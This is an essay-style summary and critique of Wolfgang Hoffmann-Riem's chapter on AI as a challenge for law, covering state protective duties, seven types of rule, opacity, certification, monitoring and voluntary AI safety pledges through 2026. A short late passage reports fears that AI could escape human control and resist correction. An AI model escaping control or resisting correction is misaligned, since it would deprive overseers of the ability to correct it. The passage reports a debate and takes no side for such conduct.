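# Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem's "Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Law and Regulation" (2020)

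## The chapter, its author and the state's responsibility for AI

"Artificial Intelligence as a Challenge for Law and Regulation" is a 29-page essay by the German public lawyer Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem and the opening chapter of Wischmeyer and Rademacher's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Hoffmann-Riem argues that the state has to guarantee "good digital governance", an order that keeps the opportunities of AI open while avoiding or at least reducing its risks. He expects private companies to keep writing many of the rules, and he sorts the available rules into seven types, from a firm's own decisions to binding state law and rules that technology carries out. But he thinks the state cannot leave the matter to corporate ethics, and that some of the law must be binding and backed by sanctions.

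Hoffmann-Riem, born in 1940, was professor of public law and administrative science at the University of Hamburg from 1974 to 2008. He served as Hamburg's minister of justice from 1995 to 1997 and as a judge of Germany's Federal Constitutional Court from 1999 to 2008. He has been an affiliate professor of law and innovation at Bucerius Law School in Hamburg since 2011, according to the biographical note in his book on law and digital change, *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* (2022).

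The editors placed his chapter before the book's two parts, which contain the other fifteen chapters. One part covers questions common to most AI systems, such as transparency and discrimination, and the other covers particular fields, such as policing, tax and medicine. Their premise is that AI regulation "affects the entire legal system and thus concerns all lawyers", and his chapter gives a correspondingly broad overview. The e-book came out in November 2019, more than four years before the European Union adopted its AI Act.

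At almost the same time, the Brazilian journal *Direito Público* published a closely related text, Hoffmann-Riem (2019), *Inteligência Artificial Como Oportunidade para a Regulação Jurídica*, in its November and December 2019 issue. The text, translated from German, appears to make the same argument in the same order, though the wording may differ. In her introduction to the issue, *Proteção de Dados e Inteligência Artificial*, Laura Schertel Mendes (2019) gives the original title as "Künstliche Intelligenz als Anlass rechtlicher Regelung". *Anlass* means an occasion or reason for doing something, but the Portuguese title uses "opportunity" and the English chapter's title uses "challenge".

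The chapter builds partly on an article about the steering of behaviour by algorithms that Hoffmann-Riem published in 2017 in the *Archiv des öffentlichen Rechts*, a German journal of public law. The Portuguese translation is Hoffmann-Riem (2019), *Controle do Comportamento por Meio de Algoritmos*. In the article, he treats algorithms as technical rules that compete with law and can also supplement it or work against it. A ranking algorithm may shape what millions of people read or buy, but the company that writes it usually works without the public process and constitutional constraints that apply to a legislature.

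### What AI is and how far its effects reach

Hoffmann-Riem describes AI broadly, as a cross-cutting technology that combines large amounts of data, computing power and special methods of analysis and decision-making so that computers approach or in some respects surpass human performance. His examples include search engines, facial recognition, driver assistance, medical diagnosis, automated administrative decisions and military uses. He borrows the legal scholar Harry Surden's definition of machine learning as programs that learn from experience and so improve over time. He adds that some people use the term "deep learning" for systems of neural networks that continue writing the programs humans began, without further human programming.

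That last description is not literally true of most systems. Training a neural network adjusts a very large number of numerical weights but leaves the surrounding code unchanged. The legal difficulty he has in mind is still real, because the system's behaviour depends on those weights, which no programmer chose individually.

AI is also seldom a product on its own in this account. It is one component of a larger IT system, and how much it matters depends on where people use it. Hoffmann-Riem therefore wants general rules and field-specific ones together, and he begins with the effects of the technology. He distinguishes three levels, for which he uses English words:

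- *Output* is what a system directly produces, for instance a credit score or an order to sell shares.
- *Impact* is the effect on the people whom a decision addresses and on third parties. He calls these micro-effects.
- *Outcome* is the wider and often slower effect on a part of society, the macro-effects.

Hoffmann-Riem uses Airbnb, the platform for short-term lets, as one illustration. The list of flats on a traveller's screen would be output, and the consequences for the traveller, host and neighbours would be impact. He is interested in the further effect on the supply of homes for permanent rent and on the hotel trade. No single booking causes that effect, and an official who checked only whether the list was accurate would miss it. His second example is financial markets, where trading algorithms can lead to developments that nobody predicted, such as sudden falls or jumps in prices,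 even if each order taken alone was unobjectionable. He also mentions Amazon, whose way of selling changes the retail trade, then the number of shops in a town, and eventually how people there live together.

These examples are uneven evidence about AI. Airbnb could squeeze the rental market with an ordinary searchable database, and Hoffmann-Riem offers no measurements separating AI's contribution from that of the platform, the smartphone or cheap flights. He would probably not see this as a problem, since he holds that law should deal with digital systems in their context and not with AI in isolation. His three levels help a legislature see what is at stake, but they do not settle liability. It becomes harder to say who caused a harm and who should answer for it as one moves from output to outcome.

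Hoffmann-Riem devotes a paragraph to China's social credit system, which he says he mentions only to illustrate what the technology makes possible. He describes companies such as Alibaba and Tencent collecting and linking data in close cooperation with state bodies and the Communist Party. He reports that the system aims to make markets work better, to steer people towards values such as honesty, reliability and responsibility in the family, and to keep state and society stable. He thinks Europeans who discuss it mainly as surveillance take too narrow a view, because it is social engineering on all three levels at once. He considers imitation on that scale extremely unlikely in Germany or western Europe, and limits his discussion to conditions in Germany and the EU. He was less reserved by 2022, when a section heading in *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* described Chinese social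 scoring as a means of extending economic and "politically totalitarian" power.

### Why data protection law covers too little

For decades, Europe regulated computing mainly through data protection law, which governs the handling of information about identifiable people and centres on protecting privacy. Hoffmann-Riem thinks this law is still important wherever an AI system processes such information. But AI systems also use anonymised data and data that was never about a person, such as machine readings from an automated factory. A trading algorithm that uses only prices, for example, could help cause a crash in which savers lose money, even though it never processed their personal data.

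Hoffmann-Riem had already made a related point about big data in his 2017 article. Even when the data include personal data, the link to a particular individual often becomes irrelevant to the analysis. A company looks for a pattern and can then treat a person as a member of a group whose other members behaved in a certain way. He concluded that traditional data protection law is of limited help here, above all with problems of power. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, defines and covers profiling, but it still starts from the person whose data someone processes, which leaves out most of what he calls "outcome".

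He argues that other branches of law are also needed, naming competition law, intellectual property law, the law on online services and product liability law, as well as the law specific to fields such as medicine, finance and road traffic. Most of this law already applies to AI without mentioning it. He treats it as an open question whether rules made for an "analogue world" still work. He adds that legal rules are only one part of what he calls a regulatory structure, which also includes procedures, staff, money, time and expertise. A well-drafted duty will achieve little if the responsible authority has nobody who can examine the system.

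### Governance of algorithms and governance by algorithms

Law is also only one influence among several. Societies deal with problems through what Hoffmann-Riem calls modes of governance: market, competition, negotiation, network, contract and digital control. State regulation has to fit the mode already in use. For instance, a legislature may only need to protect competition where competition already restrains firms, but contract law alone is less effective where a company sets terms that its users cannot negotiate. He judges the results by constitutional aims, including democracy, the rule of law, the welfare state, individual freedom and the prevention of manipulation and discrimination, and by the EU's treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights.

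Digital control is the new item on the list, and it requires a distinction between governance by algorithms and governance of algorithms. *Governance by algorithms* means that algorithms select information and steer conduct. Examples in Hoffmann-Riem's 2017 article include the ranking of posts in a news feed, the automatic completion of search terms, and default settings that reduce a user's options to one or two. *Governance of algorithms* concerns how algorithms come about, and whether and how anyone influences the way they select and steer. An example is a statute that obliges a platform to explain how it ranks posts.

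In the later article, Hoffmann-Riem ties governance *of* algorithms to their development and governance *by* algorithms to their application, which leaves it unclear where a rule about how an authority may use a finished system belongs. The 2017 version is better because it avoids this problem. In both texts, the two kinds of governance depend on each other, because it matters more who controls algorithms as they steer more conduct.

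### From private power to state duty

Hoffmann-Riem's constitutional argument starts from the fact that the controllers are at present mostly companies. Deregulation and privatisation had shifted responsibility from the state to private bodies before digitalisation went far, and digitalisation took the shift further. He observes that state-made law now plays a smaller role in shaping daily life, even though the number of state rules has grown. Google's parent Alphabet, Facebook, Amazon, Microsoft and Apple operate largely under norms that they write themselves and usually impose and enforce on their own, including against their users.

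Hoffmann-Riem argues that the state is no less responsible for individual and collective interests than before, although its instruments and its chances of success have changed. He uses the term *ensuring state* for a state that leaves much of the activity to private actors but makes sure that the result is compatible with the interests of others. It can create suitable structures, give guidance and set limits. Because the technology changes fast, it also has to keep monitoring developments and step in when things go wrong. Companies have fundamental rights of their own and may pursue profit, but they must still have some regard for other people and the common good.

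Hoffmann-Riem derives the state's obligation to act from fundamental rights. In the classical understanding, these rights protect people against intrusion by the state. German constitutional lawyers also find an "objective" content in the rights of the Basic Law, the German constitution. In this second sense, the rights are principles for the whole legal order and oblige the state to shape the law and to protect people. These duties extend to dealings between private parties, which lawyers call the horizontal effect of fundamental rights. A legislature would therefore fail to meet them if it merely refrained from spying on its citizens while firms manipulated them at will.

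Hoffmann-Riem draws on three decisions of the Federal Constitutional Court to show how it has adapted the rights to new technology. In 1983, when the digitalisation of official records was just beginning, the court recognised a right to *informational self-determination*, a person's authority over the disclosure and use of their own data. In 2008, in a case about intrusions into a person's own computer, it added a right to the *confidentiality and integrity of information technology systems*. This extended protection from particular pieces of data to the machine on which so much of a person's life is stored. In 2016 the court extended the protection to the computer's connections with other computers, as when someone stores files in the cloud, and to data on outside servers if the person could legitimately expect confidentiality. The protection also applies when someone tracks a user's movements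 on the internet. Hoffmann-Riem infers that the use of AI in such networks can fall within the scope of the right.

The court based both the 1983 right and the 2008 right on the guarantees of human dignity and the free development of the personality. Hoffmann-Riem was still a member of the court in 2008 and wrote about the new right in a law journal that year, but in the later article he does not say what part, if any, he had in the case.

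The three decisions all arose from disputes over the state's own powers to conduct a population census, secretly search computers through an intelligence service, and carry out surveillance through the federal criminal police, and none concerned a private company's algorithm. The argument that the state must also protect people from platforms therefore rests on the doctrine of protective duties, not on the facts of these cases. That doctrine is well established in Germany, but it usually leaves the legislature a wide choice of means. Hoffmann-Riem says that the mandate needs ordinary legal rules to carry it out, such as data protection law and IT security law. So the constitutional argument supports a duty to do something about AI much more strongly than a duty to pass any particular law.

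### Protecting systems and protecting people through systems

Two kinds of protection follow, with names that are easy to confuse. The first, *system protection* (*Systemschutz*), means keeping important IT systems working and safe from interference by the state or anyone else. German IT security law, for example, requires operators of critical infrastructure to take precautions against disruptions to the availability, integrity and confidentiality of their systems. Hoffmann-Riem argues that the more a digital system matters to individual and common welfare, the more the state must do to secure it, including taking precautions against AI risks that nobody can yet foresee.

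*Systemic protection* (*systemischer Schutz*) means building safeguards for people into the technology itself. Article 25 of the GDPR requires data protection by design and by default. An app that starts with its most private settings protects even users who never change them. Hoffmann-Riem sees much wider uses for this technique, including in AI. A bank's scoring system may be safe from hackers but still lack systemic protection because it treats applicants unfairly.

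Hoffmann-Riem calls protecting important areas of society from the dangers of AI a task for society as a whole, to be carried out with the help of law. He argues that it cannot be left to lawsuits by people whom a system has harmed, because individual users have practically no influence on how a system is built and often cannot tell that a danger exists. An applicant who never learns that an algorithm ranked her last, for example, will not know to sue. Even a successful lawsuit deals with only one case, and society's protection cannot depend on whether individuals sue and win.

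Complaints by individuals can change the law for everyone, as those that led to the court's decisions of 1983, 2008 and 2016 did. But those complainants were challenging statutes, which anyone can read. Hoffmann-Riem's argument holds up better for users of AI systems whose workings they cannot inspect. It shows that lawsuits are not enough, which is sufficient for his purpose because he treats system protection as an addition to individual legal protection.

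Hoffmann-Riem notes that the EU Charter, the European Convention on Human Rights and various treaties increasingly support protective duties similar to those in German law. Legal systems elsewhere may not share this premise. Constitutional rights in the United States, for example, mostly restrain government and create few duties to protect people from private firms, so an American reader could accept everything he writes about corporate power without concluding that the state has a constitutional duty to act. Lawyers elsewhere can still choose to adopt the doctrine, as some have in Brazil. The issue of *Direito Público* that carried his article also contained one on freedom of expression by Ingo Wolfgang Sarlet and Ivar Hartmann, who, according to Schertel Mendes's summary, also use the theory of protective duties to explain the effect of fundamental rights.

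## Seven types of rule, and why ethics is not enough

A state that must ensure an acceptable result while private companies do most of the work needs to know which rules already exist and where it can influence them. Hoffmann-Riem sorts these rules into seven types. He did not develop the types with AI in mind, and he proposes to examine how well each one fits the problems of AI and what changes would make it fit. The state's role grows across the first six types, from none in a company's own decisions to its largest in state law. The seventh type concerns a rule's technical form. He names weaknesses for only some of the types, and the other weaknesses in the table follow from his definitions.

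| Type | Who makes the rule | Does it bind? | Who can enforce it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's own decisions | The company | No, the company can change them | Its management | Outsiders have no say |
| Voluntary collective rules | Companies, developers or users together | Not in law | The group, through loss of reputation or exclusion | Powerful members can ignore them |
| Binding private self-regulation | An association, or a company whose standard prevails | Members in law, others sometimes in practice | The association, and courts indirectly | The industry judges its own interests |
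| Regulated self-regulation | Private bodies, within state goals, incentives or limits | Depends on the scheme | Accredited bodies, authorities, courts | A dominant company may keep the decision |
| Hybrid regulation | Private and state bodies together | Sometimes | Usually an authority | Unclear who answers for the rule |
| State regulation | Legislatures and authorities | Yes, directly | Authorities and courts | Can block useful innovation |
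| Rules carried out by technology | Whoever designs or commissions the software | In practice, if users cannot get round it | The operator, through the software | Hard to see and to contest |

### Rules that companies write

The first type covers what a company decides for itself, such as which algorithms it develops or buys, how it deals with its users and how it audits its own work. Hoffmann-Riem notes that, strictly speaking, such conduct falls outside regulation because no rule binds the company. He still includes companies' written guidelines for their own behaviour in this type, citing the AI principles that Google and the telecommunications company Deutsche Telekom published in 2018. In his 2022 book, he adds that companies word such principles as commitments but have no legal obligation to users under them.

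A company's decisions about its own business can still bind other people. In the book, Hoffmann-Riem draws on the legal scholar Heike Schweitzer, who describes digital platforms as "private legislators". eBay's terms govern how a buyer and a seller conclude a contract, and Airbnb's govern what happens when a guest cancels. Other rules, such as a platform's rating system, are part of its design. So this type includes both principles that bind nobody and terms that millions of people must accept to use the service.

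Voluntary collective rules are those a group creates or at least recognizes. Hoffmann-Riem mentions netiquette (the early internet's code of politeness), the working rules of open-source software projects, and non-binding codes of conduct. The group can punish offenders by damaging their reputation or excluding them. This may work well in a small community whose members need one another, but it is a weak threat against a company the others depend on.

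Private self-regulation is legally binding even though the state has no part in it. For instance, a trade association's statutes can oblige its members to follow a code. Hoffmann-Riem also includes technical standards so widely adopted that they bind in practice, even if a single company developed them. One example he adds in 2022 is the Robots Exclusion Protocol, which lets a website keep search engines' crawlers away from some or all of its pages. A group of experts drew it up, and companies including Google and Facebook have joined. It affects what everyone else can find on the internet, and it works only as long as the companies that run crawlers respect it.

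### Rules that the state steers or helps to write

In regulated self-regulation, private bodies write the rules and the state influences them through incentives, institutions or legal limits. One of Hoffmann-Riem's main examples is Article 40 of the GDPR, which encourages associations to write codes of conduct that spell out the regulation's requirements for their field. A supervisory authority can approve a code, and the European Commission can make a code that covers several member states generally valid in the EU. Under Article 41, accredited bodies can monitor compliance with a code. He stresses that associations are free to use these options or not, including whether to submit a draft to the authority. Under the GDPR, however, an association that intends to prepare such a code "shall submit" its draft, although it is free to have no code at all.

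A private rule can also gain legal consequences later. A working group of Bitkom, the German digital industry's association, has drawn up IT security standards that are only recommendations. But if a company ignores them and harm follows, a court may take them into account in deciding whether the company was negligent.

Courts can steer self-regulation more directly. In *Google Spain* (2014), a man objected that a search for his name led to old newspaper notices about the forced sale of his property. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that Google must remove such links under certain conditions, although the newspaper's pages could stay online. This "right to be forgotten" is now in Article 17 of the GDPR. Google set up an advisory council of European experts, which recommended how to handle removal requests.

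Hoffmann-Riem sees a clear weakness in the judgment, which lets a commercial company in an oligopoly decide whether the public can find information that somebody else published. In 2019 he wrote that this power lay exclusively with Google. That was overstated, because a person whose request Google refuses can turn to a data protection authority or a court, and in 2022 he wrote "primarily" instead. His objection still holds, since the court set out no similar route for the newspaper or its readers, who lose out if Google grants requests too readily.

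A German case that Hoffmann-Riem discusses in the book went further in controlling this kind of power. In July 2021 the Federal Court of Justice accepted in principle that Facebook may delete posts and block accounts under its own community standards. But the court required Facebook to tell users about a deletion at least afterwards and about a planned block beforehand, give reasons, let users reply, and then decide again.

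In hybrid regulation, state bodies help write the rules or decide their legal weight. For example, German IT security law lets operators of critical infrastructure and their associations propose security standards. The Federal Office for Information Security then examines whether a proposed standard would meet the operators' statutory duties. The operators contribute technical knowledge that the office may lack, and the office can reject a standard that is too weak.

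Hybrid regulation and regulated self-regulation are hard to separate. Hoffmann-Riem says that several of his examples belong to both, and he has since reclassified some of them. He classed the Federal Office's catalogues of basic IT protection, which are not binding but can serve as the basis for a certificate, as hybrid in 2019 and as regulated self-regulation in 2022. He also changed his definition of regulation. In 2019 a private rule had to be legally binding to count, whereas in 2022 it was enough that its writers wanted outsiders to follow it. A regulator can mostly ignore these labels if it asks who wrote a rule, whom it binds and who can enforce it.

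### State law and rules carried out by technology

State regulation binds people and companies directly, without self-regulation as an intermediate step. Hoffmann-Riem's examples from the GDPR include the conditions for lawful data processing, the duty to correct or delete data, and the duty to assess the impact of risky processing. He considers mandatory law indispensable for averting dangers and thinks legislatures have by no means exhausted its possibilities for AI.

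Hoffmann-Riem only sketches the last type, which he calls *technoregulation*. Algorithms can make decisions that people used to make, including decisions that apply the law. In *Big Data e Inteligência Artificial* (2020), he adds that digital control can combine with other modes of governance. This helps to explain why technoregulation fits awkwardly at the end of the scale, since the other types differ in who makes a rule and how far it binds, while software can carry out a rule from any of them. A platform's filter may enforce the company's own terms, and a tax office's program may enforce a statute. In both cases the software leaves little room for the exceptions a sensible person would make, and a mistake in translating the rule into code will recur in every case it affects.

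### The software of an automated car

Hoffmann-Riem discusses automated cars both as a field in which private standards can determine liability and as one that needs mandatory law on construction and software. To illustrate the whole scale with a single function, suppose that a car drives itself on motorways and has to hand control back to the driver when a camera fails.

The manufacturer might begin with an internal guideline that the driver must have ten seconds' warning. Nobody outside the company can enforce it, and the management can shorten the time if customers find the warnings annoying. Several manufacturers might then publish the guideline as a joint recommendation, which a company could ignore with some damage to its reputation. If their association included the warning time in its binding rules, it could discipline its members but not manufacturers outside the association.

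A court might still apply the figure to that manufacturer. If someone is injured in a crash in which the driver had only four seconds, and sues, the court has to decide what a careful manufacturer would have done. If it accepts the industry standard as the state of the art, its decision about who pays will depend partly on a number that engineers agreed on privately. A legislature can strengthen this effect by making the standard decisive for liability, or by easing liability for manufacturers with a certificate, which would be regulated self-regulation. If a public authority helped to write the standard or had to confirm that it was adequate, the rule would be hybrid.

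Liability, however, usually applies only after someone has been harmed, and manufacturers may have agreed on a figure that suited the sensors they already had. Mandatory safety law can keep an unsafe car off the road, whether or not its manufacturer belongs to an association. Technology can then enforce the rule, for example through software that prevents the automated mode from starting when a camera is dirty.

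Hoffmann-Riem expects several types of rule to apply to the same problem at once, so state law does not replace the others. For example, Germany's Road Traffic Act has required since 2017 that an automated car warn the driver in sufficient time to take over, but it does not specify how many seconds are sufficient. Engineers have to work that out, and a technical standard can record the answer.

### Ethics as a supplement to law

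By 2018 Germany's federal government had appointed a Data Ethics Commission, its parliament had appointed an inquiry commission on AI, and companies were publishing their own principles. Hoffmann-Riem does not object to such work. He thinks law and ethics overlap, and his example is a group set up by the European Commission that presented human dignity, autonomy and accountability as ethical criteria for AI, although they also have legal significance.

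Hoffmann-Riem objects to relying on ethics alone. Because AI is hard to regulate, and agreeing on rules across borders is harder still, he sees a risk that the debate will produce at best non-binding and often vague principles. He expects most IT companies, especially the dominant ones, to prefer such principles because they want to avoid sanctions and keep room to pursue their own interests. A state that settled for this would not meet its responsibility as an ensuring state. He therefore considers it indispensable to have law that carries sanctions and that the state makes or at least shares responsibility for. This law should make ethical criteria as effective as possible, and nobody should use verbal support for ethics to justify doing without binding rules.

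The point about vagueness is weaker than it looks, because statutes are often vague too. In the Facebook case, the German court derived specific duties, such as advance notice of a block, from a provision on good faith. This helped users because the court had the authority to interpret the provision and Facebook had to obey. A company's principle of fairness may be no vaguer, but the company interprets it. The point about motives is plausible, but Hoffmann-Riem supports it only with a reference to the European Commission official Paul Nemitz, and a company can keep a promise it made for selfish reasons. His argument from the state's duty is the strongest of the three. It holds even if every company is sincere, because without binding law people's rights would depend on that sincerity. But it shows only that some binding law is necessary, not how much.

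Hoffmann-Riem accepts that mandatory law can be counterproductive in fields that depend on creativity and cooperation, if it unnecessarily restricts the development of AI that society would want. But he argues that the law must secure responsibility for innovation as well as being open to it. One instrument he suggests, *innovation forcing*, is meant to do both. The legislature sets a target that nobody can yet meet but that seems achievable, and gives companies a deadline. If they miss it and the legislature grants no extension, they have to give up that type of AI. This could direct research towards a safety problem, but if the legislature misjudged what was achievable, society would lose a useful technology.

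The scale classifies rules but gives no formula for choosing among them, so it does little to help decide which restrictions are unnecessary. The private-law scholar Florian Möslein thinks legal scholarship should compare the whole range of regulatory instruments by their intensity and impact, to help regulators select and design them. Hoffmann-Riem offers only partial criteria. He wants mandatory law where there are dangers to avert. He also cites Schweitzer's view that the state should set general rules of conduct for platforms, particularly where they provide important infrastructure and individuals have no adequate alternative. An automated car clearly meets the first criterion, and a dominant search engine clearly meets the second. A recruitment program from a small supplier is harder to judge, since it can seriously harm applicants without endangering anyone's safety or dominating a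 market.

### Voluntary pledges since 2025

Google's 2018 AI principles listed applications that the company would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. It needed nobody's consent because it had adopted the principles voluntarily, whereas a parliament has to repeal a statute in public and by a vote.

Anthropic, another AI company, published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. Outsiders have no more legal control over it than over Google's principles. But Anthropic also uses the constitution in training, so it influences how the models behave. This brings it close to technoregulation, although training only makes a behaviour more likely.

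The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the US administration's name for AI, is harder to classify. President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed it in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and provides for internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by company boards. It is supposed to be "morally binding", according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. In December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls in place by 31 January 2027. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

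The accord combines features of several types. The standards are internal to each company, the six companies share the commitments, and the government helped set the dates. It most closely matches a category that Hoffmann-Riem added in 2022 for commitments that are legally voluntary but prompted by the state. His example comes from competition law, where an authority opens proceedings against an internet company and the company avoids a ban or a fine by promising to change its practices. The authority is spared difficult problems of proof, and the company can influence the terms. He warns that companies may exploit their market power to the full if they expect to settle on easy terms.

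The companies that signed the accord face less pressure than that, because their pledges did not settle any proceedings against them. The main pressure is the prospect of legislation. The White House was considering whether to make the framework binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, which would make it state regulation. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). If the board received powers over the companies' audits, the result would be regulated self-regulation. Until then, a company that misses a deadline faces no legal penalty under the accord. The voluntary route is faster, though. If the companies keep to the dates, they will have hired auditors about three months after signing, and few legislatures could pass a statute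 in that time.

Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security in November 2026. Because governments took part, it resembles the NETmundial statement of 2014, which Hoffmann-Riem classes as hybrid in the 2022 book. In that statement, governments, companies, academics and civil society groups set out principles for governing the internet. It had no legal force, and those who disregarded it risked only public criticism. The Next Web reported that the Paris Call also sets no deadlines, and that it promises outside testing only "where appropriate". Even public criticism may therefore have little effect, since a company that refuses a test can reply that it did not consider one appropriate.

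## Opacity, accountability and the legal tools against them

Binding law achieves little if nobody can find out whether a system complies with it. For example, a court cannot judge whether a bank's lending software discriminates if the bank does not know how the software reaches its results or refuses to show it. Hoffmann-Riem considers this opacity one of the main obstacles to effective law, and he thinks transparency and accountability are especially hard to secure in systems that learn.

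### Where opacity comes from

Hoffmann-Riem names several causes of opacity. One is the law, which lets companies protect algorithms as trade secrets and authorities protect them as official secrets. Germany's Fiscal Code, for instance, allows tax offices to withhold information that would reveal how their automated risk checks work. Otherwise, taxpayers could learn which claims trigger a check and stay just below the threshold.

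Another cause of opacity is that different firms develop the parts of a program and its hardware, and they may know too little about one another's components. For example, a bank might buy scoring software from a supplier that trained it on a third company's data. If the data contain an error, all three companies may be unable to explain why a particular customer received a low score.

According to Hoffmann-Riem, once machine learning has changed an algorithm, even its programmers do not know the resulting program. Engineers can print out every numerical weight in a neural network and still be unable to explain why it rejected an applicant.

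Different causes of opacity call for different remedies, but Hoffmann-Riem does not say which remedy suits which cause. A court can order a company to reveal a secret, and a statute can make suppliers pass on documentation. Neither helps if nobody knows how the system works. In that case, an authority can test the system from outside or require a simpler one. The police in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, for example, built their crime-forecasting system with decision trees, whose steps a person can follow, instead of neural networks.

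Reverse engineering, which means taking a finished system apart or observing its responses to work out how it functions, can sometimes open a "black box". But Hoffmann-Riem points out that it usually takes great expertise and expensive procedures. A rejected loan applicant doesn't have access to these, and even a well-funded laboratory's results may be out of date if the system has kept learning since it was examined.

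Hoffmann-Riem wants the use of digital technology to be broadly understandable, in any case open to justification, and as controllable as possible. This matters to users, supervisory authorities and the general public, which shares responsibility for democracy. He regards sufficient transparency as a precondition for trust, accountability and, where appropriate, liability. Its link to liability is the strongest of the three, because an injured person who has to prove a defect needs to know something about the product. Transparency is less closely tied to trust, since people trust many things they do not understand, and disclosure can reduce trust if it reveals that a system works badly, which would be good for the public though not for the company.

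### What Hoffmann-Riem takes from Wischmeyer

For the details, Hoffmann-Riem refers to Thomas Wischmeyer, one of the book's two editors, who had published a long article on the regulation of intelligent systems in 2018. He takes over Wischmeyer's list of guidelines for regulators and extends it, without marking which items are his own. The extended list asks regulators to ensure:

- that people can see how intelligent systems regulate behaviour
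- an adequate level of quality
- freedom from discrimination
- data protection and information security
- use that suits the problem
- transparency
- clear rules on liability
- democratic control and control under the rule of law
- protection of future generations from lasting damage to their living conditions
- sensitivity to errors, and the possibility of correcting them

Hoffmann-Riem says the list could be longer and that he means it to show the variety of regulatory tasks. He does not rank the items, although they can conflict. For instance, an applicant who wants to check whether her credit score is discriminatory would need to compare it with other people's scores, which data protection law may prevent her from seeing.

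He also wants lawyers to develop Wischmeyer's idea of dividing justification and control among several bodies. The idea rests on a comparison with human decisions, which are also obscure and almost never fully explainable. A court reviewing a refused building permit examines the reasons the official gave, the file and the applicable law, not the official's brain. Wischmeyer concludes that a far-reaching individual right to an explanation is neither feasible nor desirable, and that authorities and courts need organisations and procedures for reviewing machine decisions effectively.

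Under such a division, nobody has to understand everything. The person affected needs a short statement of the reasons, with enough detail to decide whether to object. A supervisory authority needs much more, including the software, the training data, the test results and staff who can interpret them. A court needs the same material when a case requires it, and usually an expert's help. The public needs to know that a system is in use, what it is for and how often it goes wrong.

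French law is an example of what a legislature can require for people affected by algorithmic decisions. Since 2017, French authorities have had to tell people on request how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, what data it processed, where the data came from and how the algorithm weighted the variables. The explanation must be intelligible, but the law exempts protected secrets. Where that exemption applies, an authority or court with access to the secret would have to check the decision instead.

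### The tools and what each is for

Hoffmann-Riem discusses only some of the possible legal instruments. He takes several from data protection law and suggests using them to protect other interests too. One of these, the impact assessment, requires an operator to examine the risks of a system before using it, as Article 35 of the GDPR does for risky processing of personal data. He considers it suitable for almost every field. An impact assessment can reveal dangers that the people affected could not have noticed, but it is a forecast, often made by the operator itself.

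In *certification*, a state body or an accredited private one examines a system and confirms that it meets certain requirements. Certification under Article 42 of the GDPR is voluntary, so Hoffmann-Riem suggests rewarding companies for it, for example with easier treatment under product liability law, and making it compulsory in high-risk areas. He cites the American legal scholar Matthew Scherer, who wants applicants to disclose the complete source code, the test environments and the system's performance in them. Companies sometimes also benefit commercially. One start-up received an offer of insurance after its software for detecting fraudulent payments passed an audit by the reinsurer Munich Re and the German Research Centre for Artificial Intelligence.

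A certificate describes a system as it was when examined. Because software changes and learning systems may develop unpredictably, Hoffmann-Riem also calls for continuous monitoring and for impact assessments after a system has been in use. The company, an outside body or both could carry these out. A recruitment program that treated men and women alike in testing might start to favour men after a year of learning from managers' choices, and only a later check would reveal this.

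Monitoring depends on records. Hoffmann-Riem suggests duties to document the software, every change to it and the training programs of learning systems, to label the data used, and to log how the system is applied. Without these records, an investigator may not know which version of a program made a disputed decision. Andrew Tutt, another American legal scholar, describes cases in which experts from IBM and Tesla could not reconstruct why their own systems had malfunctioned. Logs would narrow the search in such a case by recording what the system did, but the reason might remain unclear.

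Hoffmann-Riem considers bans or restrictions for uses where no amount of explanation may be enough. Germany's Administrative Procedure Act already allows public authorities to fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion. He expects automated administration to spread considerably, and experience with it to give legislatures reasons for new restrictions.

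Hoffmann-Riem doubts that data protection authorities should carry out this supervision, because the risks of AI go far beyond personal data. They would at least need wider powers and more staff with suitable skills. He would prefer a specialised digital agency, possibly for the whole EU, that would monitor AI and develop, or help develop, standards for performance, design and reliability. He points to Tutt's proposal for an American agency with powers like those of the Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether medicines may go on sale. A single agency could concentrate scarce experts, but it would also have to judge medical devices, trading systems and cars, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the rules must suit each field.

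Hoffmann-Riem also proposes innovation forcing, which means setting legal targets that nobody can yet meet. This could help because some of the other tools may require technology that does not exist. A legislature could, for example, give lenders five years to produce reliable explanations of scores from neural networks and require those that fail to return to simpler models. This would put the burden of opacity on the companies that benefit from complex systems, but it would work only if someone had defined what counts as a reliable explanation.

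### Uncertainty, reversibility and loss of control

Hoffmann-Riem expects legislatures and authorities to act under great uncertainty. A rule may prove useless or have harmful side effects because nobody could foresee how the technology and its business models would develop. He wants the law to leave room for innovation and to be reversible, with ways to change course if a measure misses its aim or does unforeseen harm.

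Repealing a rule does not always undo its effects. A parliament can end permission for automated lending within months, but people wrongly refused loans may by then have lost a house or a business. Hoffmann-Riem sees a particular danger in self-learning systems, which may drift unnoticed towards undesirable or even irreversible results. Monitoring and records help a company notice the drift early and restore an older version. They cannot undo permanent harm, which is a reason to require certification before use where such harm is possible.

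Hoffmann-Riem gives brain implants as an example of a danger in a limited field. He cites Mark Gasson and Bert-Jaap Koops, who warn that attacks on implants could do far more damage to life and health than ordinary cybercrime, because the attacker interferes with the body itself.

He also discusses the larger fear that AI could escape human control and become destructive to humanity. He thinks it is probably no accident that such warnings have multiplied. Some come from people who made their careers in technology, including Elon Musk, Bill Gates and Steve Wozniak. He respectfully cites the physicist Stephen Hawking's call for more attention to AI safety. But in a footnote he calls Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017) probably too alarmist, without giving reasons. None of his tools is designed specifically for a system that resists correction.

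### Credit scores and the right to an explanation

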